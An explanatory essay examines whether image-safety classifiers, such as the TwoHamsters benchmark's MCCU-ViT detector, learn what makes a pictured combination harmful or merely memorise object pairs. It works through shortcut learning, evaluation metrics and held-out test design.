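# Do image-safety classifiers memorise object pairs or learn what makes an image harmful?

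## What a classifier could learn from images of two objects

An image-safety classifier, or detector, is a machine-learning model that takes an image, sometimes with text, and predicts whether the image breaks a content policy. Online platforms run these classifiers on pictures that users post, and companies that offer image generators run them on the generated images to stop unsafe ones before they reach the user. Most detectors target things that are visible on their own, such as nudity, gore or a hate symbol.

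Some pictures are harmful only because of what they combine. A child and a bottle of wine are each harmless, but a platform may well forbid a picture of the child drinking the wine. A classifier trained on such pictures may learn what makes them harmful, or only that children and wine bottles appeared together under the label "unsafe". It would label the picture correctly in both cases, so a correct label on that picture doesn't show which one it learned.

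### Two kinds of detector

The older kind of classifier, which needs less computing power, joins an image encoder to a small head. The encoder is a large neural network, trained in advance for general purposes, that turns any picture into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar pictures. The usual choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions. The head is a small classifier, often a single layer, that the developer trains on labelled images to turn those numbers into "safe" or "unsafe". The head can be small because the encoder has already extracted most of the useful information from the picture. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained simple linear classifiers on CLIP's features, and their best model matched or statistically tied the top score on 21 of 27 image datasets.

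*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) evaluated five conventional detectors, four of which are built on CLIP. One of these, Q16, compares CLIP's numerical encoding of an image with two learned text vectors, one for morally positive pictures and one for negative ones. A classifier head can use only the information that the encoder preserves. If the encoding clearly records a child and a bottle but only faintly records who is holding what, the easiest rule for the head to learn is one based on which objects are present.

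The newer kind is a vision-language model, which takes an image and written instructions and answers in text. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built one example, *LlavaGuard*. Its instructions contain a policy of nine categories, each listing what images should not show and what they can. Under "Weapons or Substance Abuse", for instance, images should not "promote the use of tobacco, alcohol, and cannabis". The model returns a rating, a category and a written rationale. An operator can edit the policy, and the developers trained the model to change its ratings accordingly.

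The detector's rationale is weaker evidence of how it reached its verdict than it appears to be. To make training rationales under the default policy, Helff and colleagues gave a vision-language model the human rating and category and had it write a justification for them. A model trained on such text learns to produce reasons that fit a verdict, but those reasons may not have produced the verdict.

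Neither design is better in every respect. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *SafeVision* that conventional classifiers are fast but limited to the categories they were trained on. Large vision-language models are slow and expensive to run, and small ones often do worse than conventional classifiers. Putting a policy in the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that existing detectors of this kind overfit the one policy they were trained on and did badly under others.

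### Harm that arises from a combination

Compositional unsafety is harm that arises from a combination of concepts, each of which is harmless alone. A concept here is any nameable thing in an image, and two concepts in one image make a concept pair. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, who built a benchmark of 51 such pairs called TwoHamsters, give a formal definition. Let F be an ideal judge that returns 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, and let G(v₁ ⊕ v₂) be the picture that an image generator makes when it composes concepts v₁ and v₂. The pair is a case of compositional unsafety when

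F(v₁) = 1, F(v₂) = 1, and F(G(v₁ ⊕ v₂)) = 0.

A syringe and white powder qualify, because together they suggest drug use. So do a car and a wine bottle.

The last term of the definition concerns a particular picture, so it does not imply that every image with both concepts is unsafe. A wine bottle may be in the car because somebody has been shopping. Whether a picture is harmful depends on how the things in it are related, and policies often specify that relation. TikTok (2024), in guidelines it has since revised, barred showing young people possessing or using alcohol, tobacco products or drugs. That rule did not rule out showing a child at a table where the adults have wine.

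British advertising rules are more detailed. The broadcast code on the Advertising Standards Authority's website bans children from alcohol advertisements, except those showing families socialising responsibly. In these, children may appear in an incidental role, and anyone who seems to be under 25 must be "obviously not drinking". For advertisements outside broadcasting, CAP's *alcohol featuring under 25s* warns against even suggesting that someone under 25 is about to drink.

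Flagging every alcohol advertisement with a child in it would be correct without the exception, but the exception makes that rule wrong about family dinners. A policy may forbid "child plus bottle" itself, or it may forbid a harm that the pair only roughly indicates, so a tester has to specify the policy before asking what a detector has learned.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the label true. The best-known example is the cow on grass. Most photographs of cows show pasture, so a model can do well by detecting pasture. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image tagger a photograph of a cow in an alpine meadow, and it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow".

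In their main experiment, they trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras and tested it on the same animals in the same region. It was wrong 19% of the time at camera locations it had trained on and 41% of the time at new ones. The move to new backgrounds is a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the images in a classifier's training set and those it is given in testing or use.

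Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why ordinary testing misses this. Developers usually divide their images at random into a training set and a test set, so any regularity in one also appears in the other. In a toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using images where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve both the training set and a random test set. The network could classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Scores on that test set don't show which rule it learned. The experimenters discovered that their network had used position only when they moved the shapes around. In these terms, a shortcut is a rule that passes a test drawn from the training distribution but fails on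 systematically different data, where the intended rule still works.

The problem goes by several names, including spurious correlation and the Clever Hans effect, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats them together as a current risk in safety-critical uses. It affects larger models too. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 misleading correlations that cause vision-language models to make errors. Of these, 33% involve objects that commonly appear together. For example, a model may take a person walking with ski poles to be skiing. OpenAI's o3 answered 50% of questions correctly on synthetic images with a misleading feature, against 85% on ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues started from another model's errors and kept the cases where the feature reduced accuracy most, so these figures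 show that such shortcuts exist in large models, but not how common they are. Fine-tuning on many examples of misleading features helped one model, which reached 78% accuracy on kinds of feature it had not trained on, though it lost some accuracy on ordinary questions.

### Five accounts of one correct verdict

Suppose a detector flags a picture of a child drinking wine. At least five different rules could have produced the verdict.

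The classifier may rely on *pair memorisation*, meaning that it flags an image because "child" and "wine bottle" were labelled "unsafe" together in training. It would then flag any image that shows both.

A *single-concept rule* is even cruder: the classifier flags an image because it contains one particular object. "Child" and "wine bottle" each belong to four of the 51 pairs in TwoHamsters, so a classifier could learn to treat either one as a sign of harm. Having many images of lone children and lone bottles labelled "safe" in the training set would count against the strict form of this rule. It would not rule out a weaker form, in which the child contributes most of the score and almost any second object pushes it over the threshold.

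The detector could also learn a *two-concept count*, flagging any image that contains any two concepts from the list it trained on. A head can do this by addition. If each listed concept adds 0.6 to the score and the threshold is 1, an image is flagged only when it contains at least two. This rule fits the data very well when nearly all the safe training images show a single concept.

A detector that relies on *theme resemblance* uses the image as a whole. It flags any image whose embedding from the encoder is close to those of a group of unsafe training images, perhaps ones showing children near things meant for adults.

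Finally, the detector could learn the *harmful relation*, in which case it flags the image because it detects that the child is drinking the wine. Such a detector has a transferable risk pattern, a learned feature of harm that still gives correct answers for combinations that were not in its training data.

The table shows what each account predicts for the drinking child and five other images. It assumes a policy that forbids showing minors possessing alcohol or tobacco but allows showing them with adults who drink. The bottle is visible in both the family-table and drinking images. The training list includes "cigarette" and "milk", but never with a child. This matches TwoHamsters, where "cigarette" occurs only with "campus" and "milk" only with "banana".

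| Image | Pair memorisation | Single concept: child | Single concept: bottle | Two-concept count | Theme resemblance | Harmful relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child alone | pass | flag | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Wine bottle alone | pass | pass | flag | pass | pass | pass |
| Child at a table where adults have wine | flag | flag | flag | flag | probably flag | pass |
| Child drinking wine | flag | flag | flag | flag | flag | flag |
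| Child holding a cigarette | pass | flag | pass | flag | flag | flag |
| Child with a glass of milk | pass | flag | pass | flag | pass | pass |

Under the assumed policy, the harmful-relation column gives the correct answers. The image of the child drinking doesn't help distinguish the accounts, because the classifier would flag it under all of them. The images of the child alone and the bottle alone can reveal only a single-concept rule.

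The image of a child with a cigarette is a more useful test, but its result is easier to misread. A detector that had only memorised "child and wine bottle" would not flag it, so a flag is evidence against pair memorisation. A flag doesn't show that the detector understands the danger to the child, because a detector that reacts to children, to any two listed concepts, or to a general theme would flag it too. If the detector doesn't flag a child with a glass of milk, that rules out the first two of these explanations, because only they predict a flag there.

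The remaining explanations are theme resemblance and recognition of the harmful relation. Of these six images, only the family table distinguishes between them, and it is also the image for which theme resemblance gives the least certain prediction. If the training set included ordinary family dinners labelled "safe", the detector might pass the table because it resembles those dinners, without detecting who is drinking. A stricter test uses matched pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature that makes one of them unsafe.

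A classifier that labels all six images correctly could still have learned a shortcut such as "bottle close to a child's face", which is nearer to the truth than "child and bottle". Yang and colleagues record an error of this type, in which a model judged that one person was kicking another because their legs were close together. Only two of the 124 cases in their collection depended on spatial relationships.

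Real detectors also fit the columns less neatly. They produce scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts, and one detector may have memorised some pairs while following a theme for others. A tester therefore needs many images for each row and should compare how often the detector flags them across rows.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Four measures summarise such rates. Recall is the share of unsafe images that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe images that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unsafe. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.

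In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied groups of images that are harmless individually but harmful when seen together, a problem closely related to compositional unsafety. They tested detectors on 287 unsafe groups and 287 safe ones. The counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages, assuming that each detector gave one verdict per group. OpenAI's Omni moderation service received each group merged into a single picture, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, received the images separately.

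| | Omni moderation | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe groups flagged, of 287 | 47 | 217 |
| Safe groups flagged, of 287 | 10 | 18 |
| Recall | 47/287 = 16% | 217/287 = 76% |
| False-alarm rate | 10/287 = 3% | 18/287 = 6% |
| Precision | 47/57 = 82% | 217/235 = 92% |
| F1 | 27% | 83% |

Omni's precision was 82%, but it missed 240 of the 287 unsafe groups. Precision also depends on the mix of images in the test. If there were ten unsafe groups for every safe one, Omni's precision would rise to about 98% with the same recall and false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues, whose test of safety filters used roughly that ratio, warn about this and rely on recall and F1 instead.

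Plain agreement with human labels reveals even less. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports that, on 400 generated images, agreement was 59.0% for the Stable Diffusion safety checker, 73.5% for a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion and 89.2% for the Moderation API. These percentages rank the three classifiers but do not show whether their errors were missed harms or false alarms.

The choice of safe images matters most when testing a detector that may have memorised pairs. Suppose an invented test has 100 pictures of children drinking wine and 100 safe pictures, of which 90 show a lone child or a lone bottle and ten show a child at a family table with a bottle of wine on it. A detector that flags every image with a child and a bottle scores 100% recall, 91% precision and an F1 of 95%, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. If more family-table pictures replace the 90 single-object ones,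 the same detector still has 100% recall, but its false-alarm rate rises to 100%, its precision falls to 50% and its F1 falls to 67%.

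## Reading how the detector reaches its verdict

A tester can answer part of the question before running the detector on any images. If the developers have published the decision rule, the tester may find that it makes some errors inevitable. The tester can also see from the training data which shortcuts the detector could have used without making more errors in training. MCCU-ViT, the detector that Zhang and colleagues trained to score images for TwoHamsters, is a good example because they describe both its rule and its data, though with gaps. The two versions of their paper describe the detector differently. They also released its weights with a short model card, *MCCU-ViT*.

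### How Zhang and colleagues built TwoHamsters

TwoHamsters measures how often image generators draw a harmful combination when prompted for one. The detector counts the harmful pictures, since people could not check every picture. One round of tests on ten generators produced about 58,000 pictures from harmful-pair prompts alone.

The work began with a taxonomy of 51 concept pairs, based on real content policies and sorted into six categories. Hate speech and discrimination has 14 pairs, violence 12 and regulated goods nine. The other 16 cover public crises, sexual content and harassment. A language model then wrote prompts for the pairs and for the individual concepts in them.

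Two automatic filters cut roughly 100,000 prompts to 20,000. The first removed near-duplicates. For the second, Zhang and colleagues generated a picture from each remaining prompt with FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, and used CLIP to compare the picture with the names of all the candidate concepts. They kept a prompt only if its picture was closer to the target concept than to any other, and then dropped the weakest 5% of each group. The second filter removed about 60,000 prompts.

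Three expert annotators checked the remaining pictures in two rounds. In the first, each looked through about 20,000 thumbnails and removed pictures that did not show the target concepts or did not fit the intended safety status. The second round covered only the harmful-pair pictures. LlavaGuard received each picture with the names of its concepts, the harm they might do and the group they might harm, and gave a rationale and a verdict. The experts rechecked pictures whose verdict was unclear or contradicted the intended label, and decided each case by majority vote.

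Zhang and colleagues report that the experts' agreement was 0.73 on a statistic called Gwet's AC1, which they call substantial. AC1 is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. "Substantial" belongs to a verbal scale for another statistic, Cohen's kappa. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, consider that scale inappropriate for AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. A plainer reading is possible if the experts were casting yes-or-no votes. The chance term in AC1 then lies between 0 and 0.5, and a value of 0.73 means that two experts gave the same answer on somewhere between 73% and 87% of the pictures. They were also judging whether a picture fitted a label it already had, which is easier to agree on than a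 label chosen from scratch.

The core of the finished benchmark is 5,851 harmful-pair prompts and exactly twice as many single-concept prompts (11,702). Published category totals, such as 2,316 for sexual content and 171 for public-health harm, are divisible by three. The prompts therefore seem to come in triples, one for a pair and one for each of its concepts. If so, the two public-health pairs have only 57 harmful prompts between them, while the five sexual-content pairs have 772, and an average over all prompts is a poor measure of results on the rarer pairs.

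For the second version, Zhang and colleagues added 500 safe multi-concept prompts, to check whether a generator can combine ordinary things at all, and 1,520 prompts for tests with input images. All the parts together add up to 19,573 prompts, 500 fewer than the total they state.

### MCCU-ViT step by step

MCCU-ViT is a detector of the older kind, with small heads on a large encoder. The encoder is a version of CLIP, and according to both versions of the paper it is frozen, meaning that training leaves it unchanged. It turns a picture into a list of numbers, z. Three heads then read the same list. Each is a small network with two layers:

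head(z) = W₂ · max(0, W₁z + b₁) + b₂

Training determines the weights W and the offsets b. The head outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction.

One head names the first concept in the picture, another names the second, and the third, the safety head, picks a category of harm. According to the *MCCU-ViT* card, each head can also output "Safe/Other" for pictures outside its list. For a picture of a child drinking wine, the correct labels would be "child", "wine bottle" and the category for regulated goods.

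Like MCCU-ViT, the earlier detector MultiHeaded, which Qu and colleagues describe, puts several heads on a CLIP encoder. Its five heads were trained on 800 labelled images, and each detects a type of harm, such as violent or hateful content. Two of MCCU-ViT's three heads instead recognise concepts, mostly objects, people and places.

Each head picks its concept from a closed list. The published taxonomy has 35 different concepts in first position and 42 in second. If each head's list follows that order, the two heads can output 35 × 42 = 1,470 combinations, of which 51 are in the taxonomy. They could then output "child" with "cigarette", which is not a listed pair, but not "wine bottle" with "milk", because both are second concepts. A few labels describe an action or a position, such as "bathing" or "dog in front of the car", but none stands for drinking or for holding something.

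Zhang and colleagues report that the concept heads are more than 98% accurate. The figure is believable, but the images are easy. The CLIP filter had removed most of the candidates, keeping those in which CLIP could clearly recognise the target, and MCCU-ViT's encoder is also from the CLIP family.

### A lookup of known pairs

The appendix to the first version of the paper explains how the three heads produce a verdict. The safety head alone was only about 80% accurate, so Zhang and colleagues added a rule that applies when the concept heads detect two concepts with confidence. The rule looks up the pair in the taxonomy and assigns the label listed there. This raised accuracy above 99%, with a recall of 99.49% on the test set.

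A rough calculation suggests that most of that result is due to the lookup. It covers only the harmful-pair pictures and assumes that each concept head is right 98% of the time, that the heads' errors are independent and never confident, and that the safety head is right on 80% of the remaining cases. The lookup then decides 0.98 × 0.98 = 96% of the pictures, and the safety head decides the other 4%. Recall is 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.80 = 99.2%, which is close to the published figure.

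The lookup is literally pair memorisation, because the developers wrote the list of pairs into the rule. We don't need to infer this from the detector's behaviour.

The lookup can't tell a harmful picture from a harmless one that shows the same pair. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) studies classifiers of the form f(g(x)), where g names the concepts in an input x and f derives the label from those names alone. In the lookup, g is the pair of concept heads and f is the taxonomy. If g outputs "child, wine bottle" for both a child drinking wine and a child at a family dinner, f receives identical inputs and has to return identical labels. To separate the two pictures, the developers would have to add concepts to g, such as who is drinking, because training f better would not help.

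The lookup also cannot classify a pair that is missing from the taxonomy. If a picture shows a child holding a cigarette, the heads may identify both concepts perfectly, but the table has no entry for the pair. The verdict then presumably comes from the safety head, which was right about 80% of the time on the kinds of pictures it had trained on. The 99% figure is therefore no reason to expect good results on new combinations.

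Reading the rule doesn't show whether the safety head learned a crude version of the same pair list, a general way to recognise risky scenes, or something in between.

### What the second version leaves unclear

The second version of the paper no longer describes the taxonomy rule. Zhang and colleagues write instead that MCCU-ViT combines the outputs of its three heads with a "logit ensemble strategy". This normally means adding or averaging raw scores, which is simple when the heads score the same labels. Here, one head scores first concepts, another scores second concepts and the third scores categories of harm, so the detector needs a way to convert a high score for "syringe" into evidence for or against "unsafe". The taxonomy is the obvious candidate, but the description gives no formula, weights or threshold. It also no longer includes the safety head's accuracy on its own.

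The main text of the same version gives a simpler account: the safety head alone determines whether a picture is unsafe, and the concept heads only detect whether the requested concepts are present. The model card doesn't resolve the difference, because it gives no rule for turning the released code's output (two concept names, a category and a confidence for each) into one verdict.

For each image generator in the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report how often MCCU-ViT judged a picture safe when it had recognised both requested concepts in it. This rate ranges from 0.9% for FLUX.1 to 14.7% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 across the ten text-only generators, and reaches 29.9% in one test of image editing. A plain lookup would give a rate of zero, since every requested pair is in the taxonomy, so the safety head, or some other part of the ensemble, sometimes overrules the concept names. A lookup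 that applies only above a high confidence threshold would produce a similar pattern. The rates don't show whether the pictures that passed were harmless or whether the detector missed the harm.

A smaller discrepancy is that the *MCCU-ViT* card calls the released encoder weights "fine-tuned", while the paper says the encoder stayed frozen. The card's wording may just be loose. But if the encoder was frozen, anything specific to the 51 pairs must be in the heads or the combining rule, whereas a fine-tuned encoder could have learned the pairs too. A tester with access to the files can check by comparing the released weights with those of the public model the encoder started from.

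### Almost no safe pictures with both concepts

The training data would have encouraged a shortcut under either rule. The table sorts the benchmark's text-only prompts by what their pictures should show.

| What the picture shows | Label | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One concept from a pair | safe | 11,702 |
| Both concepts of a listed pair | unsafe | 5,851 |
| Several concepts in a safe combination | safe | 500, added in the second version |
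| Both concepts of a listed pair, arranged harmlessly | safe | none described |

If every picture showed exactly what its prompt requested, a detector that always answered "safe" would be right on 67% of the 17,553 core prompts. A rule that flagged every picture containing a pair's second concept would do no better, assuming the prompts come in triples, because it would wrongly flag half of the single-concept pictures.

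Pair memorisation, in contrast, would be right on all 17,553, as would a two-concept count or recognising the harmful relation. The labels therefore do not favour learning the harmful relation over detecting the mere presence of two objects.

The 500 safe multi-concept prompts do little to change this. Zhang and colleagues introduced them to test generators, and do not state that MCCU-ViT trained on pictures made from them. The data file released with the model is the text-only set of about 17,500 prompts. Even if all 500 had been in training, a classifier that only counted whether two concepts were present would still have been right on 97% of the enlarged set. A classifier that memorised the listed pairs would have lost no accuracy, unless some of the 500 show one of those pairs in a harmless arrangement.

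The checking procedure may even have removed the pictures that would have helped most. Suppose FLUX.1 had been given a prompt for a car and a wine bottle, and had generated a picture of a wine bottle among groceries in an open car boot. The picture contains both concepts but not the intended harm, so an annotator following the instructions would have discarded it. The procedure has no step for relabelling such a picture "safe". The CLIP filter could also have removed useful single-concept pictures, since a picture of a child with a prominent wine bottle in the background might have matched "wine bottle" better than "child".

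*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) analyses the same weakness in a related setting, where an image and a written prompt are harmful only together. Its controls include cases that keep just one of the two harmful parts. Let τ be the effect of one part alone on some internal signal, ρ the effect of the other part alone, and ξ the extra effect of having both. Applied to TwoHamsters, a pair picture produces τ + ρ + ξ, and the two kinds of single-concept picture produce τ and ρ. The average difference between unsafe and safe pictures is then

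(τ + ρ + ξ) − (τ + ρ)/2 = (τ + ρ)/2 + ξ.

The contrast contains the effect of the combination, mixed with half the effect of each concept alone. *Compositional Unalignment* concludes that its own measurements likewise contain the compositional signal without isolating it. Pictures with neither concept would make it possible to isolate ξ. For image pairs, though, even a clean estimate of ξ would only measure the effect of a child and a bottle appearing together, whatever the child is doing. Separating co-occurrence from harm requires safe pictures with both concepts.

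Other benchmarks come closer to supplying such pictures. Lv and colleagues matched their 1,434 unsafe groups of images with an equal number of safe groups that human annotators had verified, to catch detectors that infer a harmful story from harmless images. Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, flagged 94% of the unsafe groups but also 33% of the safe ones. A test with only single images as safe examples could not have revealed these false positives.

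*FVH-Bench* (2026) covers pictures that are harmful because of the function they serve, and includes 200 harmless controls in the same visual forms. It also tests a detection workflow whose rule is more demanding than a list of object pairs. For each harmful function, the workflow checks whether the picture has relevant content, whether the harm is substantive and whether the picture visually supports it, and then whether the context makes the picture harmless. The workflow flagged none of the 200 controls, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. Neither benchmark is built from object pairs, so neither can replace the missing TwoHamsters pictures.

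Such pictures could still have come from auxiliary safety datasets. The first version of the paper mentions these in MCCU-ViT's training, while the second mentions only TwoHamsters. General safety datasets contain many ordinary scenes, and some could well show a child near a bottle under the label "safe". The datasets could also contain combinations that a later test treats as new. To check, a tester would need the list of datasets and ideally a count of the safe images in them that show both concepts of a listed pair.

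The auxiliary data might also help explain the safety head's modest accuracy. A head that could detect two concepts together should have scored much higher than 80% if it had been trained only on TwoHamsters and only had to choose between safe and unsafe. It may have scored lower because it had to choose among several categories of harm, or because the other datasets trained it to detect something else. Whatever the reason, its score is too low for a head that had cleanly learned the 51 pairs.

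Replacing MCCU-ViT with a larger model would not by itself show whether the detector memorises pairs or learns what makes an image harmful. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision-language model, MCCU-VLM, on 9,379 examples based on TwoHamsters to explain its verdicts. Unless those examples include safe pictures of the listed pairs, MCCU-VLM could also have succeeded by recognising pairs.

### An instrument for one benchmark

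Zhang and colleagues can reasonably answer much of this criticism, because they present MCCU-ViT as a tool for auditing image generators, not as a general-purpose safety filter. The *MCCU-ViT* card says the model is for research, including detecting whether a generated picture contains a target pair, and warns against relying on it for high-stakes moderation without human review and further validation.

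A lookup is often good enough for that purpose. The benchmark's prompt already specifies a listed pair, so the detector mainly has to check whether the generator drew both concepts. Memorising the list is not a defect in a tool used only on those pairs.

The lookup is less suitable when a generator makes a picture safe while still including both objects. For a prompt with a child and a wine bottle, a cautious generator might draw a family dinner with the bottle beside the parents. A lookup would count this as a failure, as if the child were drinking, and the benchmark would understate how safe the generator is. Nobody has published MCCU-ViT's false-alarm rate on harmless pictures of the 51 pairs, so it is unknown how often this happens.

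Zhang and colleagues also make a stronger claim that this answer doesn't cover. They compared the detector with human ratings on combinations new to it, and concluded that MCCU-ViT captures transferable patterns of risk instead of merely memorising pairs. The lookup can't be what transfers, because it has no entries for new combinations. If any part of MCCU-ViT has learned a transferable risk pattern, it is most likely the safety head. A tester should therefore switch off the combining rule and record the safety head's scores separately on pairs that were absent from its training.

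## Choosing what to hold out and checking that it is unseen

A tester holds material out by excluding it from the detector's training data. The held-out material may be a new picture of familiar things, or it may include an object or even a kind of harm that the training data lacked. The choice matters because a correct verdict rules out different explanations in each case.

### Six levels of novelty

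In the table, a detector has correctly flagged an unsafe test picture. The five possible explanations are pair memorisation, a single-concept rule, a two-concept count, theme resemblance and recognition of the harmful relation.

| What is new | Example | Ruled out by a correct flag | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Another picture made from a training prompt | Memorising individual pictures | All five accounts |
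| Prompt wording | A picture from a new prompt for a trained pair | Reliance on the scenes in particular prompts | All five accounts |
| Concept pair | A child drinking wine, when training showed children and wine bottles only in other pairs | Pair memorisation | Single concept, two-concept count, theme, harmful relation |
| Single concept | A child smoking a cigar, when training had no cigars | Pair memorisation, two-concept count | Single concept (the child), theme, harmful relation |
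| Theme | A child drinking wine, when training had no minors with things meant for adults | Pair memorisation, resemblance to that theme | Single concept, two-concept count, harmful relation |
| Harm category | The same picture, when training had no regulated goods | Pair memorisation, resemblance to anything in that category | Single concept, two-concept count, a very general sense of harm |

A random split, in which the same pair may appear in both the training and test sets, tests only the first two levels. TwoHamsters has an average of 115 harmful prompts per pair, and Zhang and colleagues used 80% of the benchmark for training and 20% for testing. On average, the detector therefore trained on about 92 prompts for each pair and was tested on about 23 more. The training and test prompts could be quite similar, since the near-duplicate filter acted only on prompts with a similarity above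 0.95, where 1 means identical. MCCU-ViT's recall of 99.49% comes from this kind of split, so the score alone is compatible with all five accounts.

Zhang and colleagues added a pair-disjoint split in the second version of their paper, which brings the test to the third level. The split keeps half of the pairs out of training but allows the individual concepts in those pairs to appear there.

The later levels don't automatically include the earlier ones. A developer could remove every picture of minors with things meant for adults and still leave unsafe pictures of children with clowns and of wine bottles with cars. A detector that reacts to children or to wine bottles would then flag the child drinking wine, even though the theme is new. A tester has to hold out the theme and both concepts to rule out all four shortcuts at once.

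The further the held-out material is from the training data, the stronger the evidence from a success and the weaker the evidence from a failure. If a detector has trained on no images of regulated goods and labels an image of a child drinking wine as safe, it may have had no way to learn that the policy forbids this. The same problem can arise when a single pair is held out. "Playing card and chip" is the only pair in TwoHamsters about casino gambling, so training on the other 50 gives a detector little basis for flagging it, whereas "mosque and pig" is closely related to "Muslim and pork". A fair test holds out pairs whose harm is still covered by the rest of the training data or, for a vision-language model, by the policy in its instructions.

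### What such splits have shown in other vision tasks

Outside safety, researchers study this problem as compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) gives a standard example, in which a model is trained on blue circles and red squares and then tested on blue squares. Most of this work combines attributes with objects. A safety tester needs unseen combinations of objects, and the same paper calls performance on these "relatively understudied".

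To measure how much novelty matters, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models to name attributes such as shape, size and colour. They varied how many of these attributes a test image had to share with its closest training example. Almost every model was perfect when all the combinations were familiar, but none generalised properly when test images contained attribute values absent from training. In between, accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared attributes, even though the amount of training data and the number of combinations in it stayed the same. On two of the six datasets, most models scored close to 100% when every test image shared at least two attributes with a training image, but did poorly when some shared only one.

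Camposampiero and colleagues conclude that researchers should take this level into account whenever they compare results, and the advice also applies to pair-disjoint safety tests. Suppose we describe a picture by its person, object and action. A child drinking wine shares two of the three with an adult drinking wine, but only one with a child playing in an arcade. Two tests could both hold out "child and wine bottle" and differ greatly in difficulty, depending on which of the other two pictures was in training.

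Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied how many combinations a model needs to train on. They arranged two concepts, such as colour and shape, in a grid with the same number of values for each, trained on some cells and tested on the others. In the basic setting, with three values per concept and two training combinations for each value, networks trained from scratch were nearly perfect on the training cells. On the others, accuracy fell by about 78% for naming digits but by only 3% to 17% for some other concepts. With one training combination per value, using four times as many training images still left drops of 60% to 80%. Training on more combinations helped much more, and on most datasets accuracy on new combinations passed 90% when training covered at least three quarters of the grid. These figures favour the models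 because the researchers chose each model's best checkpoint by its score on the test set.

TwoHamsters is sparse by this measure, because its 51 pairs fill 3.5% of the 1,470 cells in its grid of first and second concepts. Models that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch on less than a tenth of a grid did no better than chance on the remaining cells.

MCCU-ViT should do better than that, because its encoder is pretrained and it also trained on pictures of each concept alone. Uselis and colleagues tested a similar design, with small classifiers on frozen features from CLIP and other large models. These classifiers beat the networks trained from scratch, but still improved when training covered more combinations. Camposampiero and colleagues found that pretrained models generally did worse than those trained from scratch. However, they fine-tuned their models, which had been pretrained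 on ImageNet, a much smaller dataset than CLIP's, so their result is less relevant to a frozen CLIP encoder.

Both groups asked only what a picture shows. A safety detector must also judge how the things in the picture are related, which is probably harder. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Boulbarss, 2025) tested whether models can match colours and relations to the right objects in new combinations, using scenes with one object, two objects, or a relation between objects. The model ViLT was by far the best in the two-object scenes, but every model struggled to combine relations with objects reliably. Recognising a child and a bottle in a new pair is therefore weak evidence that a detector can tell who is drinking.

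### Holding out "child and wine bottle"

Suppose a tester retrains a detector on TwoHamsters, leaving out "child and wine bottle" but keeping the other 50 pairs. That pair is then new to the detector, but both concepts still appear in unsafe training pictures, children with arcades, priests and clowns, and wine bottles with cars, Buddha statues and pills.

A detector could flag the held-out pair by simple addition. Suppose it gives 0.8 points each for a child and a wine bottle, 0.3 each for a car and an arcade, and flags any picture that scores more than 1:

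| Picture | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Child alone | 0.8 | pass |
| Wine bottle alone | 0.8 | pass |
| Child and arcade (trained) | 1.1 | flag |
| Car and wine bottle (trained) | 1.1 | flag |
| Child and wine bottle (held out) | 1.6 | flag |
| Car and arcade (never trained, harmless) | 0.6 | pass |

The detector gets every row right, and the held-out pair has the highest score of all. Yet it has learned nothing about children drinking.

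The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Let s be the points for a concept and t the threshold. To flag the two trained pairs, the detector needs

s(child) + s(arcade) > t and s(car) + s(wine bottle) > t.

Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

[s(child) + s(wine bottle)] + [s(car) + s(arcade)] > 2t.

At least one of the brackets must then exceed t, so any detector that adds up points in this way and has learned the two trained pairs must flag either a child with a wine bottle or a car with an arcade, regardless of what the objects are doing. A picture of a car parked outside an arcade is a useful test, because a detector that gives all four concepts similar points will wrongly flag it. But the detector in the table passes that test too. To reveal its error, the tester needs a safe picture with a child and a wine bottle, such as a family dinner, which also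 scores 1.6.

Other pairs make this shortcut less likely. If a tester holds out one of the 51 published pairs at a time, both of its concepts remain in other unsafe pairs in only seven cases, one remains in 24, and neither remains in 20. "Child and wine bottle" is one of the seven, and "mosque and pig" is one of the 20. If pictures of mosques alone and pigs alone stay in training with the label "safe", a single-concept rule would not lead the detector to flag the two together. A correct flag would then be evidence against that rule, though the detector could still be flagging the image by counting two concepts.

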